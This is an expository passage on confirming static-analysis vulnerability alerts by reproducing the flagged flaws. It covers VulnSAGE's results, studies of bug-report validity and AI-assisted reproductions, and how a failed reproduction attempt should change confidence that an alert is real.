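Demonstrating a flaw by triggering it can remove most of the uncertainty about whether an alert is real. In *VulnSAGE*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that assesses alerts and then tries to trigger the flaws it classifies as real. They ran it on alerts from five scanners across 200 popular C and C++ projects.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts from the scanners | 45,440 |
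| Alerts judged real | 1,040 |
| Distinct suspected defects | 486 |
| Suspected defects that could run in the test environment | 154 |
| Defects reproduced | 104 |
| Reproduced defects with a maintainer's response | 26 |
| Defects confirmed by maintainers | 24 |

A defect counted as reproduced if the project crashed, or a memory-checking tool reported an error, at the operation or in the function the scanner had flagged. The location matters because a crash elsewhere could have another cause. Maintainers rejected the other two defects they responded to because the behaviour was intended. In those cases the demonstration showed what the program did, but whether that was a flaw depended on what the project was meant to do.

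Two systems with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their verdicts they can demonstrate. On 87 labelled alerts from real projects, VulnSAGE was right 77 times, and LLM4SA, an earlier model-based system, was right 75 times. Attempts to trigger the alerts each system judged real succeeded for 25 of VulnSAGE's alerts but only three of LLM4SA's. VulnSAGE had recorded the conditions needed to reach the faulty operation. It could also look up more code while building the test, which gave it an advantage beyond the quality of its verdicts.

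Klieber and colleagues also had a model write programs to trigger the reported flaws. They first checked whether each program was a valid test, and this check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm. Without such a check, a program could cause a crash by misusing the code, for example by passing a null pointer to an internal function that never receives one in normal use.

### Reproduction details in ordinary bug reports

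Reproduction is also linked to validity in ordinary bug reports. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (*Copilot or Culprit?*, 2026) analysed 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects, using language models to label them and people to resolve disagreements. They compared the 68,773 reports that maintainers had clearly accepted or rejected, adjusting for factors such as the project and the date.

Reports without reproduction steps had 17% lower odds of being valid. If 50% of otherwise similar reports with steps were valid, about 45% of those without steps would be. When reporters had used AI to reproduce or test a bug, the odds were 2.25 times as high, with a wide interval of 1.16 to 4.38. An increase of 2.25 times would raise 50% to about 69%. Using AI to write the report made no clear difference.

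These are correlations, which may arise partly because real bugs are easier to reproduce. Maintainers may also find it easier to confirm a report they can test.

Reproductions included in reports can also be unreliable. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproductions that reporters had identified as AI-generated (24%), compared with 5% of the others. With so few examples, the true rejection rate for the AI-generated group could be from about 12% to 40%. When a critic attaches an untested script to a flag, someone therefore has to check the script as well as the flag.

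Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of their own on bugs that AI had found by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. They reran each reproduction on the latest version of the software and checked that it used the code properly. Maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and gave no clear verdict on the rest. One rejected report described a weakness that maintainers didn't consider worth fixing, and the other described failures that appeared only with memory-checking tools switched on. The acceptance rate can't be credited to the checks alone, because fuzzing starts with an observed failure, whereas many other AI reports start with a suspicion about the code.

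### When a probability is still needed

A 90% confidence score adds little for a developer who can rerun a test and see the reported failure. The test shows that the flaw is real only if the failure occurs at the reported place in the real program, not in an altered copy. As in PROBE, the trigger must also be realistic and the behaviour unintended. Any remaining uncertainty is then mostly about how serious the vulnerability is.

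A failed attempt proves much less. VulnSAGE reproduced 25 of the 35 real defects that it had correctly kept in the labelled tests, or 71%. Suppose an alert has a 90% chance of being real, attempts to trigger real defects succeed 71% of the time, and attempts to trigger false alarms never succeed. After one failure, the chance that it is real is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.29}{0.9\times 0.29+0.1\times 1} \approx 0.72.$$

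If nobody can run the test, the chance stays at 90%, because there is no new evidence. The researchers could not test 332 of VulnSAGE's 486 suspected defects, which needed an environment other than their test container. A triage tool should therefore record "tried and failed" separately from "could not try". Chen and colleagues leave VulnSAGE's verdict unchanged in both cases, since a clean run may not have reached the faulty state.

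Precise analysis also leaves some alerts unsettled. With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT kept 58 of the 160 false alarms, often because the analyser was too imprecise or the harness only approximated the functions the driver called. Those 58 alerts and the 40 for real bugs still needed review.

A confidence score could help a team decide which of those 98 alerts to read first, but it would need to be calibrated on similar alerts. EVIDENT's dismissals raised the share of real bugs from 20% to 41%, so scores calibrated on all 200 alerts would probably be too low for the remainder. Adjusting for the new base rate might not be enough, because the remaining false alarms are the hardest to rule out. If a team demonstrates the easy bugs first, the scores could instead be too high, since the remaining alerts would include a smaller share of real bugs.
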